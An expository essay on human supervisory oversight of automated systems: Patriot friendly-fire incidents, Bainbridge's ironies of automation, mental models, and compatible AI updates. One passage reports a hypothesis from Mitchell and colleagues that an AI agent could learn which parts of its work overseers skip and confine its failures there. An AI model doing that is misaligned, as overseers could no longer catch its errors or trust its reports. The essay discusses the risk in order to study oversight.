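# Human-on-the-loop oversight and the operator's mental model of a changing system

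## Supervising an automated system: the basic ideas

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Armies run some air-defence batteries this way, and a driver watching a car steer itself does much the same job. The concept dates from the 1960s, and its older name is supervisory control, a term that *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) traces to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. More recently the arrangement has spread to AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out a task in many steps, editing files or running code while their users watch.

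The operator is the person who supervises the system in use, as distinct from the people who developed or own it. She may have little to do for long stretches. When the system fails, she has to notice and do something useful about it, often quickly, so she needs a working picture of how the system behaves and where it goes wrong. Meanwhile, developers keep changing the system by retraining it, patching it or swapping the model inside it. Any of these changes can make her picture wrong, and some can stop her from forming one at all.

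### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the control cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a continuum from manual control to full autonomy. A person in the loop keeps selected key functions and makes all or most of the decisions. A person on the loop sets goals, monitors and steps in when necessary, while the system handles every aspect of the operation automatically. At full autonomy, nobody guides the system or can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a matching definition of an out-of-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and deliver force without any human input.

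The easiest way to tell the positions apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. For example, the Patriot air-defence system in semi-automatic mode fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

Drzymala and colleagues divide the supervision of air defence systems into five capacities: understanding how the mission, the system's settings and one's own role fit together; setting the system up accordingly; monitoring its data and reading them correctly; responding to them; and adapting to new conditions. Hawley adds that the operator on the loop does not control the system directly, but works from status information that a machine, typically a computer, passes to her. Much of what the operator knows about the situation may therefore come through the same equipment whose failures she has to catch.

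The US military uses other terms for these positions. Its directive on autonomous weapons, which Scharre (2023) annotates in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but is designed to let the operator intervene and terminate an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first category roughly to in-the-loop control and the second to on-the-loop control. The same article shows that the operator's position depends as much on how people use a machine as on the machine itself. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop because the drone can fly the whole mission cycle alone. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's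 chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

Some specialists would drop the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" altogether. Writers in War on the Rocks, a military-affairs outlet, argue that these terms falsely imply continuous human oversight. The objection partly applies to AI agents too. Many agents pause to ask the user's permission, which looks like in-the-loop control, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Between pauses the agent runs unattended. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. A user of such a system is on the loop for several steps and then briefly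 in the loop, though her actual role depends on whether she reads what she approves.

The overseer and the user can also be different people. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while staff monitor the conversation for signs of danger. Mitchell and colleagues point out that with agents, one person usually fills both roles, overseeing the agent while trying to get her own work done.

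### Knowing when to trust the system

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) defines a mental model as a knowledge structure that people use to describe, explain and predict the world around them. An operator's mental model of an automated system has at least two parts, which a medical example helps to distinguish.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital system that predicts whether a patient will need readmission after discharge. Patients at high risk go into a support programme, which is costly but makes readmission less likely. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year of using it, a doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. In the paper's example, she decides every case herself, so she is in the loop. If the system instead enrolled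 patients automatically while she watched the list and could add or remove names, she would be on the loop. Her knowledge of the system would then matter more, because its mistakes would take effect unless she acted.

She has learned a mental model of when to trust the system. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues write such a model as a function, m: x′ → {T, F}, where x′ is the features of a case that the person can see. The value is T if she trusts the system to get that case right and F otherwise. This is a deliberate simplification; a richer model would give a probability or take account of how confident the system is.

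She is trying to model the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those on which it fails. In the same notation, it is a function f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, where x is the full input, h(x) is the action the system recommends, and T means the recommendation is correct. The error boundary is different from the decision boundary, which separates the patients the system predicts will be readmitted from the rest, so a doctor can know exactly whom the system flags without knowing when it is wrong.

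The operator's mental model can be wrong about where the system is reliable in two ways. She may distrust the system where it is right and waste effort overriding good decisions, or she may trust it where it is wrong. For an operator on the loop, the second mistake is harder to notice, because trusting the system means doing nothing and her screen doesn't indicate the mistake.

The boundary's shape partly determines how hard it is to learn. Suppose the system fails only on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor could remember that rule, though at first she might distrust the system for all young patients, or only for young men if she happened to see the errors among them. If the system also fails on older patients with high blood pressure, the rule gets longer. If it fails on only nine in ten of the patients the rule describes, no simple rule will be exactly right. Bansal and colleagues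 call a boundary parsimonious if it is simple to state, and non-stochastic if it separates errors cleanly from successes.

Even a doctor who pays close attention cannot always predict when the system will be wrong, because she and the system have different information. She may know that a patient does not take his medicines when the electronic record does not show this, while the system may have recent test results that she has not seen. Two patients who look the same to her may therefore differ in the system's data, and it may be right about one and wrong about the other for no reason she can observe.

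### Knowing how the system works

A mental model also includes how the system works internally. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) uses a distinction from Kulesza and colleagues' work on recommendation systems between a functional model, which represents how a person could use a system, and a structural model, which describes how it works. Knowing when to trust the system is part of the functional model. A structural model of the readmission system might include the records it reads, the weight it gives to earlier admissions, and what it does when a blood test is missing.

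A person can have one of these two kinds of knowledge without the other. The doctor may be an excellent judge of when to believe the system and have no idea why it succeeds. The engineer who built it may understand every component and not know that it does badly on one particular ward. Structural knowledge has the advantage that it can apply to cases nobody has met yet. If the doctor knows that the system treats a missing blood test as a normal result, she can work out what will happen when the laboratory's connection goes down, which she could not predict from her experience of the system's past successes.

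A structural mistake can also lead to misplaced trust. In a proposal for a research workshop, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) describe a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on an exclusion list. She may let it work beside confidential data, and so send the data to an outside company. They also warn that researchers use "mental model" interchangeably with related ideas such as folk theories, and measure it by interviews, prediction tests or asking people to draw. Two studies of users' mental models may therefore not have measured the same thing.

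### Situation awareness and automation bias

A mental model is knowledge that the operator carries from one day to the next, while situation awareness is her grasp of what is going on now. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The doctor perceives that today's list is shorter than usual, understands that the missing names are mostly elderly patients who live alone, and anticipates that some of them will be back on the ward within the month.

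Only the first level comes more or less directly from the display. For the other two, the doctor has to apply her mental model to what she sees, so if her model is outdated, she can read every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. She has to keep track of the automation as well as the patients. Drzymala and colleagues call it "insufficient mode awareness" when an operator has lost track of what the automation is doing and cannot predict its next step.

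Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is easy to confuse with a bad mental model, because both end with the operator letting an error through, but the remedies differ. A doctor who wrongly believes that the system is reliable for elderly patients needs better information. Repeating that information may achieve very little for a doctor who already knows the system is unreliable for them but approves the list without enough checking at the end of a long shift.

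### The three steps of recovery

Recovery means detecting a failure, working out what is wrong, and returning the system or the task to a safe state. The US weapons directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, with causes including coding errors, jamming, human error, and unanticipated situations.

Detection, diagnosis and action can each go wrong separately. For AI agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists a different measurement for each: the delay before anyone detects a failure, errors in attributing its cause, and effects that remain after the system is restored. The steps also require different knowledge. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. On this account, anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its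 state, and a model of how it behaves. A person who controls the process through an AI system also needs a model of how that system behaves.

To detect a failure, the doctor must look at the system's list and compare it with what a sensible list would look like, which requires medical knowledge but little knowledge of software. She decides where to look hardest based on when she trusts the system, so she is least likely to catch failures among the patients for whom she trusts it. Results are a poor substitute for checking the list, because a readmission may come weeks after discharge, and if an enrolled patient stays well, she cannot tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

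To diagnose the system's behavior, the doctor needs structural knowledge, which means knowing what data the system reads, how it uses them, and what has changed recently. Suppose she notices that an 84-year-old woman with four admissions in the past year is not on the list. The blood results may have failed to arrive, the hospital may have installed a new version of the system on Monday, or the system may be right because of something in the record that the doctor has not read. Knowing when to trust the system does not help her choose among these explanations.

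To act, overseers need to know the controls and the effects of using them. *Secure human oversight of AI* groups this knowledge with knowledge of the system as "epistemic access", without which overseers may be unable to correct an output at all. The doctor can add the patient by hand, suspend automatic enrolment, or ask the technical staff to restore last week's version, and each option has side effects for other patients. Overseers must also be able to act in time. The weapons directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose design lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Leveson's design principles include providing controls that work in small steps and making errors visible while people can still reverse them.

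*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the purpose of oversight as monitoring the system, detecting risks or failures, and intervening, without separately mentioning the middle step, diagnosis. Intervening without a diagnosis is sometimes enough. The doctor can add the 84-year-old woman to the list without knowing why the system left her off, but the doctor won't know which other patients it has missed.

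### Updates, fine-tuning and error mitigation

An update is any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour, including retraining, new code and replacement of the model. In Bansal and colleagues' example, the developer replaces the readmission system with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Wrong predictions fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 patients. Suppose that most of the 50 errors were on younger patients, whose cases the doctor checked, and that all 20 of the new errors are on elderly patients, whose cases she does not check. More errors may now get past her than before, even though the system makes fewer. A compatible update introduces no errors on cases the earlier version handled correctly, so this update is incompatible.

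Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change or specialise its behaviour. Fine-tuning a system already in use is a kind of update with a narrow aim, which can mislead people about how much will change. Suppose the hospital opens a heart unit and trains the system further on that unit's records. Everyone expects its predictions for heart patients to change. But the training may also alter parts of the model used for all patients, so that the prediction for an elderly man with a broken hip shifts as well. The doctor isn't warned about this change because nobody expected it.

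Error mitigation covers measures that prevent, correct or mask errors before the operator meets them, such as patches, filters, automatic retries and fallbacks to a second system. Here the hospital might leave the predictive model alone and add a rule that any patient over 75 with three admissions in the past year goes on the list, whatever the model predicts. This improves the list, but the doctor sees fewer of the model's mistakes, and people learn a system's error boundary largely from feedback on its mistakes. Replacing the model made a correct picture of it false overnight, while the rule can keep a new doctor from ever forming a correct picture. A doctor who joins after the rule was added may conclude that the model is good with elderly patients, when it was the rule that put them on the list. That doctor then has no reason to doubt the model's prediction for a patient of 74, whom the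 rule doesn't cover.

When a system keeps changing in these ways, its operator's mental model may not stay accurate enough for her to recover from its failures. There are four views on what to do about this. The first is that the operator's role should be eliminated, because people cannot reliably watch a machine for hours and then take over from it, however well they once understood it. The second is that the operator should stay, and the developer should change the system slowly and in ways that leave her existing knowledge true. The third is that the operator should be kept up to date through training and information about what has changed. The fourth is that her mental model will often be out of date, but that frequent updates, together with automatic recovery that does not wait for her, make the system safer than one that changes more slowly under a better-informed supervisor.

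## The view that people cannot do the job of supervisor

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that anyone can do the on-the-loop operator's job reliably. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot air-defence system, writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". If that is right, operators would often fail even with a good, up-to-date mental model of the system.

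### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants in which a computer ran normal operations and a person took over when something went wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" starts with the designer, who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and they tend to be hard, since the easy ones were automated first.

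Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare an operator to take over. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent her time watching screens may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She may cause swings herself and struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or her own clumsy correction. She also takes over only when something is wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

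The operator's knowledge of the process deteriorates in the same way. According to Bainbridge, people build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state, which manual operators used to get by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who has to act at once must decide with very little information.

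Bainbridge argued that people also cannot do the job of watching the system and calling an expert if anything looks odd. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Northwest Airlines flight that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew had relied on an automatic warning to catch such mistakes and had not checked by hand. The warning did not work, and all but one of the people on board died in the crash.

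Finally, Bainbridge argued that an operator who must check the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator cannot redo its calculations as it runs, so she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is a weak check on them.

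An operator who began with an excellent mental model of the plant would gradually lose it through disuse, even if no engineer ever altered the software. Updates make the problem worse, because the little she still remembers may no longer be true.

### Experiments on taking over

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in the laboratory. Their participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with varying levels of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. At the lowest level, people worked without it. At the intermediate levels, it recommended an option, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. At the highest level, it made every decision alone. Then the expert system failed and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

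People who had been out of the loop took longer to decide after the failure, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. They had taken in the information but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from doing the task to watching it. Such a delay matters far more to a missile crew than to a doctor going through a list of patients.

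Kaber and Endsley then tested finer divisions of the work. Thirty university students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate boxes of different colours and sizes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. Nobody could eliminate them all, so players needed a strategy. Ten levels of automation split four jobs between the student and the computer: monitoring the screen, thinking up options, choosing one, and carrying it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute.

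The students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped to carry it out, and let the most through when they had no help. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises this line of research as showing that higher levels of automation made people less able to recover from failures.

How well people recover therefore depends on how much of the task they keep, so poor recovery is not a fixed human limit. But the arrangements that helped did so by giving people back some of the task, which moves them towards being in the loop. To that extent, the results support the complaint about the on-the-loop position itself. They are not decisive, however, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of how much to automate as having "somewhat mixed results". A ten-minute trial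 also cannot show how months of disuse affect an expert's skill or how hours of boredom affect her attention, so these experiments do not test the most worrying parts of Bainbridge's argument.

Endsley later reviewed several decades of such research in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) and described an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over.

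### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failure of on-the-loop oversight involves Patriot's automatic mode, in which it fires by default. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that they had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles that was briefly operational in the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision, so they had to accept the mode more or less whole or leave it off.

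The Army initially told crews to leave Patriot's automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews turned it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. Despite reported near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was delighted with the system. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but it had no effect. The Army later reduced its crews' experience and training. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a report on the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, he describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".

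During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to engage such a missile in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and they shot the jet down.

Commanders now wanted a second look before each shot. They kept the units in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. To prepare for it, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Since the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

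The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The workaround was a precaution meant to give people more control, but it made this mistake easy by changing what their order did. Bringing a launcher to ready sounds like a preparation, and the director meant it as one, but with the system in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, it had become the last step before firing.

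US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) hit friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he argued that extensive automation with a poorly trained crew can amount to a fully automated system, regardless of how the manual describes it.

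The Army developed a software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. When a unit used it in an operational test, Hawley's team again saw friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. A decade later, Hawley reported that such incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

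This record is strong evidence against the hope that new software will make the supervisor's job manageable. It is weaker evidence about the limits of human ability, because the crew that tested Build 6 had completed its training events without reaching its performance targets. However, another of the Army's fixes put the operator back in the loop rather than relying on supervision alone. A setting called Weapon Safe prevents unintended automatic firings by requiring operators to explicitly consent to each engagement.

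### Laws that require an overseer

Hawley writes that Patriot and similar systems had already operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. Officials and developers would confidently declare that they had met it when they had little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

Ben Green found a similar weakness in civilian policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. His main objection is that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Officials who are allowed to overrule an algorithm may still not recognise when they should.

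Green also argues that such policies do harm by making it easier to adopt a bad system. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the blame can fall on that person instead of on the people who bought or built it. The reprimand the Army board wanted for Patriot's tactical director fits this pattern.

He would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the case. This is more practical than banning human oversight, and it allows that some overseers could pass the test.

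Much of the research behind Green's critique concerns officials in the loop, who decide each case themselves with an algorithm's advice. Applying it to operators on the loop requires an inference. But if people struggle to spot bad advice when they consider each case themselves, they are unlikely to do better when the system acts first and they only watch.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on Green's work when they discuss AI agents. They note that, under the EU's AI Act, overseers are supposed to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias, interpret a system's outputs and override them when necessary. They object that such frameworks barely address whether a person could realistically do all that at each decision.

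### How overseeing agents can weaken the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so somebody has to supervise it while it runs. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than the supervisor can read them, so the supervisor relies on shortcuts. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

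The agent does the work that used to keep the supervisor's skills sharp. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about people new to a task, who may hand it to an agent before learning to do it themselves. These users would be the later generation whose skills already worried Bainbridge's contemporaries.

The paper mainly adds a feedback loop to the older argument. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by signals such as how frequently users reject their work. An alert overseer may examine a plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may approve it because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version is then harder to oversee, though nobody intended this. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent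 able to predict which parts of its work the overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its failures to those parts.

This would be a particularly bad kind of update for an operator trying to keep up with a changing system, because the system would be changing in the direction she was least likely to notice. But the loop is a prediction from a position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, who did not measure it in a deployed agent. Some of their evidence for declining skills also comes from rather different activities. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that an experienced programmer will fail to stop an agent from deleting a database.

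They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow a multi-step plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents' abilities change so fast. This second reply would be much weaker if agents changed more slowly.

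### From "often fails" to "cannot be done"

The evidence shows that people often supervise automation badly, even when they are clever and motivated. This does not mean that nobody can do the job under any conditions, and most of the specialists who make the case do not claim that.

Bainbridge devoted much of her paper to remedies. Alarms can take over the watching, with further alarms to check the first ones if necessary. Operators can keep their skills by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. If they have to check the computer's decisions in detail, engineers can make it decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even when this is less efficient. She thought only some parts of supervision were impossible for people, namely watching unaided for rare events and checking a faster and better-informed decision-maker in real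 time.

Bainbridge also distinguished between failures by their speed. If a process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down. If it fails within seconds, only a reliable automatic response can deal with the failure. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process. She wrote that people working without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers". On this reasoning, the claim that the job "cannot be done" is close to the truth for a crew with less than ten seconds to identify a Tornado jet, but much less plausible for a hospital doctor who can spend a morning investigating why a patient is missing from a list.

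However, in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the field's standard solutions. They think solutions such as training and procedures can worsen the problem they are meant to reduce. Bainbridge had already noticed one such case, in which organisations train operators to follow written instructions but keep them in the system to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

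The Patriot figures are not conclusive either, because they cover only eleven engagements, all of them occasions on which the system fired. They leave out any bad shots that operators prevented, so we cannot tell from the 18% how much worse the system would have done alone. The crews were also poorly prepared, so their record is weak evidence of what supervisors can achieve. A defender of the pessimistic view could answer that the US Army had money, decades of experience and warnings from its own researchers, and still did not produce well-prepared crews. Hawley admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work.

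The alternatives to a human supervisor also have problems. Leaving Patriot in automatic mode without operators in 2003 would have saved neither aircraft. Returning every decision to people has drawbacks too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force insisted on authorising each Patriot shot, although a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to ask permission. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for this predicament, in which automation is too unreliable to leave alone but people do not step in reliably enough to supervise it.

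Mitchell and colleagues think that organisations can make the middle ground safer. They propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and overseers who do not benefit from approving the work. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This would let an organisation measure whether its own people can do the job, which is close to the evidence that Green wants agencies to provide. If an overseer missed most of the planted errors, the organisation would have good reason to redesign the job or abandon the system. Catching nearly all of them would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the job is impossible. However, the test can only include kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

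Despite his pessimism, Hawley still supports the prudent use of highly automated weapons. A crew that had to approve every shot against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles could be overwhelmed, and a crew that trusted the system too little could fail to use it when it was needed. He asks users to accept that the system is fallible, and he wants expert crews and a development process that lets engineers rethink a design after seeing people use it. Crews should build trust in the system gradually, learning from experience when to rely on it and when to check it more closely. They can only learn this if the system's behavior stays much the same for long enough.

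## The view that the system must change slowly and compatibly

Some researchers think that developers are responsible for keeping a system stable enough for its operators to learn. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues make the main argument in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). An update can make an AI system more accurate and still leave the person and the system performing worse together, as in the hospital example. They tested this on people and measured how often ordinary retraining causes it. Bansal and colleagues say that developers optimise almost exclusively for the system's own performance, so they have little reason to notice the problem.

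### Defining a compatible update

The idea of compatibility comes from software engineering, where a new version of a program is backward compatible if older software that depends on it still works. Here, the operator's mental model takes the place of the older software.

Let h₁ be the old version of the system and h₂ the new one. As before, m(x) is true if the user trusts the system on input x. Let A(x, u) be true if u is the right action for x. An update is *locally compatible* with that user's mental model if, for every x,

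[m(x) ∧ A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

An update is compatible if the new version is right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. If a doctor trusts the readmission system only for elderly patients, new errors on young patients do not break compatibility for her, because she checks those cases anyway. They would break it for a colleague who trusts the system for young patients.

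A developer with thousands of users can hardly track what each of them believes, or ship a different version to each. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a *globally compatible* update, which leaves out the user's trust altogether. For every x,

A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

Such an update is locally compatible with any mental model anyone might have. It is also a very strict standard, since one new error in a million cases violates it. For practical use they define a compatibility score:

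C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors.

An update can have a high compatibility score and still be dangerous, because the score counts every new error equally, whether or not anyone is likely to catch it. Suppose the old readmission system was right about 950 of 1,000 patients, and the new one makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients the old one got right. The score is 930/950, or about 0.98, but all 20 errors are in cases the doctor has stopped checking.

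### The box-sorting experiment

Bansal and colleagues built a web game to test whether incompatible updates hurt people's performance, and hired players through MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each player worked with an AI called Marvin to label boxes as defective or not. For each box, such as a blue square, Marvin recommended a label. The player could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The game then showed the result.

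Players could see a box's shape, colour and size but not its contents. The game assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could become good at judging boxes, but players could learn Marvin's error boundary, for example that it failed on blue squares.

The game lasted 150 rounds. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, and an update at round 75 raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the error boundary stayed the same. For another it changed compatibly, so that if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third group, the new boundary included boxes that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. In both groups whose boundary changed, the rule describing Marvin's errors grew from two features to three.

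Players who received the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when Marvin failed, while those who received a compatible update did better. Among players who received the incompatible update, performance rose as they learned when the original Marvin failed, levelled off, fell after the update, and levelled off again.

This is good evidence that the effect exists, but poor evidence of its size outside the laboratory. The players had no expertise to draw on, whereas a doctor might recognise an absurd prediction even for a patient group in which she trusts the system. The whole boundary also moved between one round and the next, and a more gradual change might disrupt people less or be harder to notice.

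Other features of the game probably make the problem look milder than it is. Players learned after every round whether they had been right, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient comes back. Players also had to decide about each box, whereas an operator on the loop can keep relying on an outdated mental model of the system without making a choice.

### What an outdated mental model costs

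The game's payoffs give a rough estimate of the damage. Before the update, a player who accepts every label earns nothing on average, because 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0. A player who always presses "compute" also earns nothing. A player with a perfect model of Marvin accepts the 80% of labels that are right and computes the rest, earning 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a box.

Now suppose Marvin improves to 85% and its new errors do not overlap with the old ones, so the whole 15% falls on boxes the player trusted. This is the worst case, and the players in the experiment may not have faced it. Out of every 100 boxes, a player who keeps her old model still accepts the same 80, but Marvin is now right on 65 of them and wrong on 15. She earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a box. A newcomer who accepts everything earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1.0 cent. The experienced player's old model is now worse than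 no model, because she trusts Marvin on every box it gets wrong and double-checks only boxes it gets right.

Even when the new errors are scattered at random over all the boxes, the experienced player earns only 0.8 cents, still slightly less than the newcomer. With a fully compatible update, she keeps earning 3.2 cents without learning anything, and earns 3.4 once she works out which boxes she can stop checking.

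These numbers also support changing the system slowly. In the worst case, a player with an outdated mental model earns 3.0 cents less per box than she did before the update. Once she has learned the new boundary perfectly, she earns only 0.2 cents more than before, so she needs 15 boxes of perfect play to make up for each box she handled with the outdated model. If she needs 20 boxes to relearn Marvin, she comes out ahead only after 300 more. If the developer replaces Marvin again before then, she would have been better off with the original. This assumes that the original would have stayed 80% accurate, but real systems can become less accurate as conditions diverge from their training data.

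The payoffs also determine how compatible an update needs to be. If a player trusted exactly the boxes that the old Marvin got right, the compatibility score C is the share of those boxes that the new Marvin also gets right. She earns an average of 4C − 16(1 − C) cents on each of them, so she loses money whenever C is below 0.8. In general, if a right answer earns g and a wrong one costs l, she needs a score of at least l/(g + l) to avoid a loss. This minimum is 0.5 when a mistake costs as much as a success earns and 0.99 when it costs 99 times as much, so an update that would be tolerable in a film-recommendation system could be disastrous in an air-defence battery.

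### How compatible are ordinary updates?

Bansal and colleagues then measured compatibility on three real prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, a borrower will fail to repay, or a patient will die in hospital. They used both logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network, training the old version of each on 200 examples and the new version on 5,000. The table gives averages over 500 runs. Performance is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

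| Method | Task | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

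Every new version performed better than the old one, but every compatibility score is below the 0.8 that a player needs to break even in the box game. The new mortality model had the lowest score, 0.40, because it made errors on 60% of the cases that the old model got right. The neural network scored 0.76 on the same task with a larger gain in performance, so a big improvement does not have to be incompatible.

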